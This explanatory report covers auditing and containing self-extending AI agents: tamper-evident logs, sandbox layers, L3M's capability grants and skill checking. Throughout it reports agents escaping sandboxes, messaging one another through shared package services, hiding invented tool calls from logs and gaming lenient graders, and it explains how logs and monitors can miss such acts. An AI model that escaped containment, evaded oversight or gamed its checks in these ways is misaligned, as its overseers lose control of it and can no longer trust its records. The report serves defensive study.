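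| 3 | Agent ran the helper | 7be2 | d095 |
| 4 | Session ended | d095 | 3f68 |

The signer holds a signed copy of the last hash, 3f68. Now suppose somebody changes entry 2 to "Agent read a file", which hides the origin of the helper. The check that fails depends on how much else they change:

- If they change only the text, an auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 52d9, but the log still gives 7be2. The check of the entry's own hash fails at entry 2.
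- If they also replace that hash with 52d9, entry 2 passes. Entry 3 still gives 7be2 as the previous hash, so the link between the two entries fails.
- If they recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards, all the checks inside the log pass. The last hash is now c817, though, and the signer's copy is 3f68. Only the comparison with the outside copy fails.

Deleting entry 2 would leave the numbers 1, 3 and 4. Renumbering entries 3 and 4 would close that gap, but the last hash would again differ from the signer's copy.

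Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets the logger prove that an entry is still present and that today's log extends yesterday's, without the auditor rereading the whole log each time. The work for a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's length, so a million entries need tens of steps.

None of this stops anyone from changing or destroying the log. Nobody could alter a tamper-proof log, whereas a tamper-evident log can be altered but a check reveals the change. Vendors sometimes promise a tamper-proof log when they have built a tamper-evident one. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, advise buyers who read "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

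The protection also covers only what the recorder wrote while it was still accurate. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain, then made it leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed its checks in all 28. A chain would also have preserved the false outputs in OpenAI's transcripts.

### Entries that were never written

If an action never reaches the recorder, the chain links the entries before and after it, and every check passes. Zhao and colleagues prove that better signatures cannot fix this. They compare a history in which an agent takes only approved actions with one in which it takes the same actions plus an unapproved one, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor cannot use any rule based only on the log to tell which history took place.

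Sequence numbers can reveal missing records if a component outside the agent numbers each action before its record can go missing. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a separate count for each channel, such as tool calls or writes to memory. If records 41 and 43 arrive, 42 is missing. But if the log numbers only the entries it writes, an omitted action never gets a number and leaves no gap.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated lost records to test how well a counter could recover the true number of actions. When records disappeared one at a time, the counter's 95% interval contained the true number in 94% of trials. This coverage fell to 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the numbered gateway, and to zero when records disappeared in blocks of twelve.

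Missing records are harder to detect with a counter when they come at the end of a log, because if records 44 and 45 never arrive, the sequence stops at 43. Regular heartbeat entries can reveal the loss. The recorder writes one every minute, for example, even when the agent is idle, and a separate system raises an alarm if one doesn't arrive. A heartbeat shows only that the recorder is running, not that it still receives the agent's tool calls. It is more informative if it includes the current action count and the latest hash, which the separate system can compare with its own records.

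Independent records can reveal actions that bypassed the log. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the account. The gateway's records don't show which of these happened, so explaining the discrepancy requires another record.

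In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a transparency log. If the services took part, the owner would have a record that neither the agent nor the company running it had written.

Dai and colleagues built a second record that does not depend on the outside services. It logs the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs started and the files changed, and the harness cannot write to it. They compared it with the harness's own record to find entries the harness had left out or made up. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 altered records. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, and the check for omissions found real gaps in SWE-agent's records. Human readers, who saw a different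 set of records and had no second record to compare them with, spotted only 37% of the altered ones.

The second, outside record can be incomplete. If a program's final output never goes back to the model, the record shows only whether the program succeeded or failed. Whoever keeps this record could also rewrite it, although Dai and colleagues found that the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs matched their record exactly.

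Where no counter covers everything, Theodoro estimates the number of missing actions by a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the activity logs and an inspection of the system's final state both show 60 actions, the logs alone show another 30, and the final state alone shows another 10. The final state shows two-thirds of the logged actions (60 of 90). If it also shows two-thirds of the unlogged ones, those 10 are two-thirds of 15 unlogged actions, so 5 are in neither record. With $a$ actions in both records, $b$ only in the logs and $c$ only in the final state, the estimated number missing is $bc/a$.

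In a live test with failing log relays, the 95% interval around this estimate contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults. If those count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which no longer clearly shows that the interval meets the study's 90% target.

The method assumes that actions missing from the logs are as visible in the final state as the logged ones. In a simulation where logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that the final state could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, and the output gave no warning. An agent that hid particular actions could cause this selective loss. The estimate is therefore better suited to broken equipment than to concealment. The live test included no agent trying to distort the estimate.

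Operators can also prevent some gaps in the log by failing closed, which means blocking each action until its record is safe. A system that fails open carries on without the record. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites a gateway for language models whose first audit queue silently lost data in production, and a common policy tool that discards its oldest log entries when its buffer fills. Failing closed avoids this kind of loss, but a fault in the recorder then stops the agent's work.

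### Tracekit Box

Ghosh (2026) describes Tracekit Box, an open-source system that combines several of these ideas. It runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card, and everything that leaves the machine has to pass through an exit controlled by the host computer. At each exit, the host consults a signer that the agent cannot reach. Before a network connection, a file change or a command started from the host goes ahead, the signer decides whether to allow it. It also signs a record of other events, such as the use of a password.

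The agent never holds the real passwords and keys. It gets placeholders, and the host substitutes the real values only in requests to approved sites. If the agent tries to connect to a site not on the operator's list, a person has two minutes to approve the connection. The agent returns its work as proposed file changes, and the signer approves or rejects each file before the host writes any of them. A new skill that the agent saved with its project files would have to go through the same review.

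The system fails closed. It won't start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses to run unrecorded, and if the signer stops responding, the host blocks all commands and connections. If the host cannot save a record that a reviewer would need, it stops the machine and counts the loss in a separate gap record. At the end of a job, the operator can export the signed records as a single file. Anyone with that file and its trust file can check the signatures and the hash chain offline. Ghosh's demonstration produced 102 signed records that passed this check, covering 7 commands and 39 connections among other events.

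All 13 end-to-end tests passed on real hardware. They included attempts to reach a blocked address and to send a password in the wrong part of a request. Ghosh also fuzzed 15 parts of the software, feeding them large amounts of malformed input, and found nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have let a real credential reach another site while the signed record, though unaltered, listed only the approved one.

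These tests were scripted. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape, and Ghosh has not measured how much the system slows work down. In every published run, the signer ran under the same user account as the software controlling the sandbox. The agent could not reach the signing key, but another program under that account could have forged records. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a separate account and adding a witness on another computer.

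The larger limitation for self-extending agents is that Tracekit Box, by design, records what crosses an exit but not what happens inside the machine. A script that runs a hundred commands leaves one entry, plus a record of whatever it does at the exits. If the agent rewrote a helper and ran it entirely inside the machine, the log would not show each step. On most encrypted connections the host records the destination but not the content, so an agent could still send prohibited data to an approved site.

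Ghosh chose not to put a monitor inside the machine because the agent could stop it or feed it false information. A future version might add one and compare its records with those from the exits, so that a mismatch would at least be visible.

### Actions and intent

Even a complete log of an agent's actions does not establish why the agent took them. A logged reasoning trace proves only that the model produced those words, and Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that the words can be a poor guide to what drove the behaviour. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that a logged human approval does not show what the approver understood.

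Readers can easily mistake an agent's own account for independent evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to investigate agents' records and to say which of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points, though they were often right about what had gone wrong in a run. An audit report should therefore separate what independent records show the agent did from what the agent said about it.

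### Volume, privacy and unread records

Detailed logging produces a lot of data. Zheng and colleagues recorded six coding agents working together and still had 3,153 events after merging related ones. Dai and colleagues' outside record was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, mainly because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. Storing only what the checks needed would have reduced this to 1.08 times.

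Logs can also contain customer data, private code and passwords, so an outside copy must be protected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator reveal selected ones to an auditor. Deletion is harder because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. The aiAuthZ design computes its hashes from fingerprints of the sensitive contents, so the operator can later erase those contents, keep the record that a decision took place, and still verify the chain.

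The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. According to Zhao and colleagues, the logging requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

Even a well-protected log is useful only if someone reads it. Crosby and Wallach designed their system around auditors who repeatedly challenge the logger, because tampering becomes evident only when somebody checks. Anthropic's transcripts contained its models' break-ins, but Anthropic found them only when it went back to look. Software can continuously check hashes, heartbeats and mismatched counts, and monitors can look for suspicious behaviour in the log entries. Alarms from these checks need to reach someone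 with the authority to stop the agent.

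## Limiting what self-written code can reach

A protected log lets people find out what self-written code did, but usually after the code has run. Containment limits how much damage the code can do before then. Operators normally arrange it in layers, each of which restricts something different:

| Layer | How it limits code | What it is meant to stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
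| Process | The operating system restricts which files and operations one program can use | A helper reading or changing files unrelated to its job | A flaw in the operating system's kernel, which enforces the restriction |
| Container | A group of programs gets its own view of the files and network but shares the host computer's kernel | A helper disturbing other work on the same computer | The same kernel flaws |
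| Virtual machine | The code runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | Code that takes over its own system and then reaches the host | A flaw in the simulation, or in anything it shares with the host |
| Network | Connections go only to approved destinations | Sending data out, or attacking other systems | Misuse of an approved destination |
| Credentials | The code gets no passwords or keys, or only narrow ones | Acting on other services with the operator's authority | Harm within the permissions of a key it holds |

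Krzyzanowski (2020) explains in *Application Sandboxing* that the process layer is useful for software from untrustworthy sources, such as games by unknown developers. A self-extending agent is itself the unknown developer, and it also decides when to run the software.

Even a sandbox that works may give an agent too much authority over the services it is meant to reach. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, discusses an agent that could call a gym's reservation service. The network rules worked, but nobody had tied the agent's permission to a particular customer, so it could act on anyone's reservation.

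The agent's output can also cause harm outside the sandbox. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which an agent wrote a file inside its sandbox and a trusted program outside later ran it. A speaker from OpenAI said at an AI Engineer conference that the important boundary is between where the agent works and where its output will eventually run. A skill library crosses that boundary by design, since the agent writes a skill in one session and runs it in another, perhaps with wider permissions.

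### Layers that fail together

Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if both depend on a service that an agent can take over once in 200 attempts, they fail together at least once in 200, which is at least 50 times as often. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's agents exploited a dependency of this kind in 2026.

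Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the agents' only permitted route to the network was a service for downloading software packages. By late May, agents had found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They then turned the same service into a message board to communicate with one another.

In a later passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green adds that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behavior. Separating two sandboxes offers little protection if both read from the same store. A skill library shared by many agents has the same weakness.

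Shared credentials create similar problems. If the key an agent uses to save its results can also change the network rules, anyone who obtains the key can get past two layers. The 19 July break-in at OpenAI exposed credentials from its security monitoring tool, so the containment failure also put the monitoring at risk.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox and check the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. In a wider security effort that began in April 2026, it retired some shared internal services and required others to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

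### How L3M bounds a program before it runs

An ordinary sandbox lets an agent write any program and then restricts the program while it runs. L3M also restricts what the agent can write. Eisenach and colleagues built it in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about programs written in it. If someone changes L3M in a way that breaks a proved property, the new version doesn't build.

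In L3M, a grant lists what an agent may do. A human writes the first grant. When an agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each permission in its grant. Each token is a value inside the running program that specifies that permission's limits, such as the folders the agent may write to or the websites it may contact.

Every operation that touches files, the network, other programs or the model needs a token, and code without the right token cannot express the request. The harness checks the token's limits again just before the operation reaches the operating system.

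A web page might persuade the model to publish the project's private code. The model can then request publication, but nothing it reads can create a token. Eisenach and colleagues assume that such persuasion will sometimes succeed completely, and aim to limit the damage to what the grant already allowed.

When an agent writes a new tool, the tool's type serves as its permission request. A type is a description that the compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program) checks the code against. In L3M, this description lists the kinds of access the program wants, so a person can see what it could do without reading the code. The harness admits the program in three steps:

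1. It checks the program's form before compiling it, because compiling Lean code can itself run code. It accepts only a single expression built from approved parts, and refuses any attempt to create a token.
2. It checks the code against the declared access. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails at this point.
3. It checks that self-written programs may use that kind of access at all, and offers the program to the model only if the agent already holds the necessary tokens.

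L3M would not accept the coding agent's test helper in its original form, because a self-written program in L3M cannot start a shell (a general command line) or build software. The helper could still read saved test results and match the errors to recent changes, but the agent would first have to run the tests with another tool.

Nobody has to approve a program that passes these checks because, as Eisenach and colleagues note, it can add to the agent's capabilities without expanding what the agent is authorised to reach. But if the agent was originally given more access than it needed, a new program may be the first to use the excess. L3M doesn't solve that problem, which Zhang and Zhang raised about permissions for whole sessions or repositories.

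### Narrowing grants and approving exact bytes

An agent in L3M can start other agents, but it cannot give them permissions it lacks. If the parent's grant is $G_p$ and it requests a grant $G_c$ for a child, the harness starts the child only if

$$G_c \le G_p$$

which means that everything the child may do falls within what the parent may do. The harness refuses a wider request outright and does not trim it to fit. No agent can issue a grant to itself.

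A parent also lends its children part of its budget of model calls. If a parent with limit $L$ lends its children $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ calls and has $r$ left, then $\sum_i c_i + r \le L$. A parent with 100 calls that lends 30 to one child and 50 to another has at most 20 left, and it cannot get more work done by starting more agents.

Some code needs more power than a self-written program is allowed, such as build instructions, which start other programs on the computer. An agent may edit these instructions, but a human must approve them before they run. L3M stores the approval where no agent can write, as a hash of the instructions, the files they include and the scripts they call. Any edit to these therefore blocks the instructions until a human approves the new version. The model also can't pass its own arguments to an approved run, because they might change what the approved code does.

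Two agents can divide the work in a similar way. One writes and builds the program but is not allowed to run it, while the other runs exactly the version it receives and cannot change it. The build still needs its own sandbox, because build tools can run code before the finished program starts.

Splitting permissions can also limit how much private information leaks. Suppose one agent can read a private project but has no network access. It sends questions to a second agent, which can search the web but cannot see the project. Let $S$ be the private material, $E$ everything the second agent sends to the outside world and $Z$ the public information involved. If the first agent's messages have a fixed total length of $k$ bytes, then

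$$I(S; E \mid Z) \le 8k$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much $E$ reveals about $S$ to someone who already knows $Z$. A 200-byte question limits the leak to 1,600 bits, however many pages the second agent fetches. That is too little for most source code but plenty for a password. The limit also fails if the agents can signal in some other way, for instance through the timing of their messages, and L3M does not yet enforce it.

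For other actions, L3M requires a review only if it could not undo the action and no token already limits the action's reach. A second model then reviews the request, and the first can defend it. A human decides only if the two models still disagree, which happened for 2.4% of reviewed shell commands in one experiment. Review increased model calls per attempt by about 85% and made no clear difference to how many tasks the agent solved.

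### Which of L3M's guarantees are proved

Eisenach and colleagues separate what they have proved from what they assume:

| Property | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Links between folders, which the software checks as it runs |
| Tokens | The harness creates a token only if the grant allows it | Forgery of tokens, which automatic checks on the code are meant to prevent |
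| Self-written programs | An admitted program directly names only approved parts | Whether all the checks together contain malicious code |
| Grants | Every descendant stays within the first agent's grant, plus its ancestors' own code branches and mail | Anything a human grants later |
| Budgets | One round of loans cannot exceed the parent's limit | Later loans and returns |
| Undo | L3M can restore a file it recorded before an edit | Anything already sent elsewhere. The proof also assumes that the storage system returns what it saved |

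The third row is the most important for self-extension. The proofs cover individual checks, and Eisenach and colleagues support the combination of those checks with argument and tests. Nobody has proved that a malicious program cannot affect the computer while L3M is loading it. The guarantees also depend on Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel, a small amount of code in another language and the human who writes the first grant.

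The proofs do not cover some other dangers. An agent allowed to read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. L3M lets a human give one agent both private code and unrestricted network access. It also offers an unsandboxed shell, which must be granted explicitly, and none of the confinement arguments apply to it.

An agent working on L3M's own source code could weaken a theorem until a bad change satisfies it. The build would then succeed even though the protection was gone. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than that agent to own the specification and the tests.

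### The Infinity Machine and its protected grader

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent built around this kind of separation. The agent can edit its prompts, tools, skills and accumulated advice, but it cannot write to a protected part that contains the grading programs, hidden test data, version history, budget and rules for accepting changes. The protected part also records tool calls itself and never relies on the agent's report of what it ran. This should prevent the agent from hiding invented tool calls by removing log markers, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

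When the system proposes a change to itself, the protected part first checks which files the change affects and rejects any change that alters a protected file by even one byte. It then tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of which it holds back from the improvement process. The change fails if the score on either set, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.03 or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.

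A human reviews any gain above 0.3 before it can take effect, because a sudden large improvement can mean that the agent has found a fault in the grading.

Ganesan applied the system to fourteen problems with known scoring rules. It improved on published results in several of them, but the original version of the agent produced all of those improvements. Only one self-derived change, a set of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, reached the acceptance test. It raised the score on the first set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the score on the held-back tasks at 1.000, but the system rejected it because it doubled the cost. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. The rule about large gains remains untested.

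Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round of attempts. In one case, an agent asked to design the smallest neural network that could add two numbers rewrote four of its network's five parameters as constants, which the parameter counter ignored, and reported a one-parameter network. In another, an agent submitted hundreds of supposed planet sightings of a kind the checking program failed to limit. Ganesan reports that two of the checking programs stayed exploitable for a full round. In two of the four cases, the agents had openly described the loophole in their notes or reports before Ganesan found it in the scores.

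A more worrying failure came from a scoring error rather than cheating. In a fully autonomous run, the system wrote its own verifier for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Networks with fewer comparisons are better, but the verifier gave them lower scores. The known record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, and a better network with 179 would have scored only 0.364. Neither the validation step, nor a separate agent trying to break the verifier, nor the agent writing the final report caught the error. It didn't affect the outcome because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but if one had, the system would have failed to report a real discovery.

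Protecting the grader stops an agent from rewriting it, even if the grader is wrong. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or leave the sandbox, but did not search the transcripts systematically for them.

### The dispute over whether sandboxing is enough

The events of 2026 exposed what Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes as a clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Many security specialists see the incidents mainly as failures to configure, update and monitor ordinary computer systems. Many AI safety researchers think capable agents will keep finding ways out of any sandbox useful enough to work in, so developers must also change what the agents try to do.

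Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Anthropic's incidents support this view, because the sandboxes were open to the internet all along. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It later reviewed recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software and found models exploiting configuration mistakes, but none that had broken through the sandbox itself to reach forbidden outside resources.

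Green describes similar failures at OpenAI. An internal team saw an agent posting to a message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted in early July, when traffic from the agents crashed the package service. It then rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Better practice would have given OpenAI several chances to limit what followed.

But good practice alone would not have contained the agents, because they first escaped through flaws nobody had known about. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the July attack, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra argues that developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will look just as hard for holes.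 Cotra wants common standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat on tests.

Anthropic has some evidence that training affects how hard a model tries to escape its sandbox. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model was inclined to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, misbehaved less. The simulations do not show how often a model would escape in practice, but they suggest that models will make fewer attempts if developers fix flawed training exercises.

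In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, a tester told an agent running GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine and counted three successes. The agent first used known flaws, then previously unknown ones after the tester fully updated the software. It did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine with few features and a focus on security, but it crashed the host computer and might have escaped with more time.

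Schneier (2026) agrees in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an ordinary virtual machine will not hold such an agent. Neither source shows that every sandbox will fail. Trail of Bits recommends simpler virtual machines, rapid updates, fewer permissions, active monitoring, shorter sessions and a fresh environment for each use. A fresh environment is less effective for a self-extending agent because its skill library must survive the reset, and any bad code in the library survives too.

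Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) place their account between the two communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Anthropic also combines the two views, blaming its own incidents on both poor operational security and the models' recklessness and biased reasoning.

The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. The first says better practice would have prevented most of the recorded harm, and the second says it won't prevent harm from more capable agents. They can both be right. More incident reports like the current ones are unlikely to settle the dispute, because a month with no reported incidents might mean that a sandbox was strong, that no agent tried to leave, or that nobody noticed one leaving.

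A better test would give successive models the same time and money to escape from a minimal, fully updated sandbox with a checked configuration. The models would need explicit instructions to escape, so that failure showed a lack of ability rather than not trying. The results would favour the first view if such sandboxes kept holding as models improved, and the second if each new model escaped through unknown flaws faster than engineers could fix them. Incident reports could help if they included whether an agent used an open setting, a known flaw or a new one.

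The existing results hint at a trend but don't measure it, because the models, sandboxes and testers were all different. The early Mythos Preview found no new way out of an up-to-date sandbox in tests reported in April 2026, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an updated ordinary virtual machine in August.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have each model try to escape the sandbox before an evaluation, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Publishing the results, including the failed attempts, would provide much of the missing evidence. For now, an operator should use a minimal, updated sandbox and, because it may still fail, keep valuable data and powerful credentials out of reach of anything that escapes.

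### The cost of forbidding self-extension

An operator could avoid many of these problems by not letting agents keep code they write. The price would be some loss of usefulness, and Eisenach and colleagues provide one of the few measurements. They gave agents 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computer tasks, with three attempts at each. All versions used the same model, Claude Opus 5:

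| Setup | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks switched off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with no shell, but with self-written programs | 27.0% |
| L3M with no shell and no self-written programs | 24.3% |

Removing self-written programs lowered the score by 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37. This difference is too small to show much, and the researchers had not encouraged the agents to write programs. Each task was also independent, so the agents had little opportunity to benefit from a program they had saved weeks earlier.

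Removing the shell hurt L3M's performance much more. Eisenach and colleagues note that L3M without a shell still solved about two-thirds as many tasks as it did with one. The loss looks larger when counting individual attempts, since successful attempts fell from 34 to 18. Claude Code outperformed every version of L3M, perhaps partly because nobody had tuned L3M for performance.

An operator can also let an agent write code for a task, then delete the code when the task is done. The Infinity Machine offers some support for this compromise. Its agents wrote their own search programs in fresh sandboxes, and those programs led to new results, while the system's attempt at permanent self-improvement added nothing. But Ganesan carried lessons from one session to the next by hand, in notes about what earlier agents had tried, so forbidding an agent to keep anything may mean that a person has to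 keep those lessons instead.

Pressure to give agents more access is likely to grow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now treats it as routine to give its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. The paper argues that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could cause has grown with the agents' abilities and access. It also argues that companies give up more by not using agents as the agents take on work that once needed a whole team.

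That argument is stronger for capable agents in general than for agents that keep their own code. Published measurements do not yet show a large benefit from keeping it, so an operator with sensitive systems would lose little by starting with the feature off. An operator whose agents repeat the same work every day has more to gain and could measure the saving before deciding whether it justifies the extra checks.

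## Checking code the agent has written before it is kept

An operator who lets an agent keep its own code needs to check each skill the agent writes before the agent can retrieve it. At that stage, the skill is a short file that nothing else depends on, so it is easy to reject.

Public skill formats mostly leave the operator to check a skill's code. In Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and many other agents now use, a skill is a folder of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a skill can declare what access it needs, but the standard does not require the declaration to be enforced. A single approval lasts indefinitely, and the major community marketplaces don't require a security review.

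### Five questions about a new skill

Suppose the coding agent from the first section has just written its test helper. Before the helper enters the skill library, a reviewer can work through five questions:

1. **What changed?** The reviewer compares the skill with the last approved version, including its description and instructions as well as its code. Small changes are easier to check. Shah and Kathrotia also find that editing one module at a time works better than rewriting a whole harness, which can break other parts.
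2. **What permissions does it ask for?** The helper needs to read the project and run its tests. It has no obvious use for the network.
3. **What does it touch when it runs?** A trial in a sandbox shows which files, programs and connections the helper uses. The reviewer compares these with the permissions it requested.
4. **Where did it come from?** The reviewer looks at the session that produced the skill, and at any older skills or outside text the agent had read. AgentLoupe's file labels are one way to preserve that link.
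5. **Who approves it?** This should be a curator, a trusted party outside the agent who reviews and signs skills.

The cheap questions come first, so the reviewer can reject a helper that wants needless network access without running it.

These questions don't cover how well the helper does its job. Self-improving systems such as the Infinity Machine often test that already, but a helper that left gaps in the audit log could still score well.

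### What no checker can decide

No program can do the whole review perfectly, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If a yes-or-no question is about what programs do, rather than what their text looks like, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no program can answer it correctly for every program. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent uses only approved APIs, the interfaces through which programs call other services.

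The proof is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever switch off the audit log. Take any computation $M$ that leaves the log alone, and write a program $q_M$ that carries out $M$ and switches off the log if $M$ ever finishes. Then

$$q_M \text{ switches off the log} \iff M \text{ finishes}$$

so the checker could also tell whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

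*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The program breaks a safety rule only if it finds one. To clear it, a checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

If a program is going to break a rule, anyone who runs it for long enough will see the violation. But a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still break the rule on the next one. Pérez-Acle therefore suggests writing rules that a program can visibly satisfy, such as "Record the start of the run before changing any file", because a short record can show whether the program complied. No such record can confirm that a program will obey "Never interfere with the log", so an operator has to enforce that rule by other means.

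Rice's theorem does not make any particular skill impossible to check, and most programs may be fairly easy to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6% broke a safety rule. An eight-step test missed 30% of the violators among the longest programs, but a test of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. But when Pérez-Acle tried seven checkers that took shortcuts, each on a program written to defeat it, all seven were wrong at every time limit.

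An agent's skills probably fall somewhere between these two cases. An agent that can keep revising a rejected skill until it passes is in effect searching for the checker's mistakes, even if its only goal is to finish the task. Operators should limit these retries and keep the rejected versions for a person to review.

### Why restricted languages and permissions still help

A checker can avoid approving anything unsafe if it is free to reject some safe programs too. Let $P$ be all the safe programs, $O$ the ones the operator needs to allow, and $A$ the ones the checker accepts. The checker is good enough if

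$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

The checker has to accept every program the operator needs and no unsafe ones, but it does not have to recognise every safe program. The Linux kernel already uses this approach for small add-on programs called eBPF programs, admitting only those its verifier can prove safe. L3M similarly requires self-written programs to use only approved parts.

The checker also rejects some useful code. Pérez-Acle measured this in tiny simulated machines by accepting only those that contained no forbidden operation. This rule accepted 72% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47% of those with five. An operator who relies on a crude rule may therefore lose more useful code as skills grow longer.

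Time limits also help. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that if every program stops within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, running a program will show whether it is safe. This can be slow, as Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole time limit on some programs.

Limiting what the agent's code can access removes much of the need to predict what it will do. If a test helper cannot reach the audit log, the reviewer doesn't need to work out whether its code would ever alter the log. The reviewer still has to consider harm the helper could do within its permissions, such as quietly skipping failing tests.

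### Four detectors on skills that agents wrote

Static scanning means examining code without running it, usually by searching for known risky patterns. It is quick and cannot trigger harmful behavior in the code. However, most scanners were designed for code that outsiders submit, and skills an agent writes for itself can be harder to judge.

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted eight malicious skills among 232 ordinary ones in a library. Coding agents sometimes retrieved a planted skill while working and copied its harmful code into a new skill. The researchers ran four detectors on both the submitted skills and the ones the agents had written. The detectors included Bandit, which scans Python code; Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content; and Prompt Guard, a model trained to recognise malicious instructions.

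| Detector | Submitted skills: caught | Submitted skills: false alarms | Agent-written skills: caught | Agent-written skills: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Bandit, after a small rewrite of the harmful code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Llama Guard | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

Bandit caught the most infected agent-written skills, 85%, but it relied on one recognisable pattern, and a small rewrite reduced the figure to 7%. The name list flagged none of 275 infected skills, even when Wu and colleagues gave it the name of every planted skill, because the agents chose new names for their copies.

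Prompt Guard flagged 43% of the clean agent-written skills but only 11% of the infected ones. Llama Guard also flagged clean skills more often than infected ones, as did Bandit after the rewrite. In these tests, a skill flagged by any one of these tools was less likely to be infected than a skill the same tool did not flag.

The study used one family of attacks and only eight submitted skills, so its percentages may not apply to other malicious code. The sharp drop after a small rewrite is relevant more generally, because any scanner that depends on a fixed pattern has this weakness.

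### What an alarm is worth

Even Bandit's better result would be hard to use, because most skills are harmless. Suppose a library has 10,000 agent-written skills and 100 are malicious. Bandit would catch 85 of those and miss 15. It would also flag 19% of the 9,900 harmless skills, which is 1,881 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms (85 of 1,966) would be real.

In general, if a fraction $p$ of skills are malicious, and a detector flags a fraction $r$ of the malicious skills and $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are real is

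$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

A person who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 330 hours to check them all. After a few hundred false alarms, that person might start approving skills without reading them properly.

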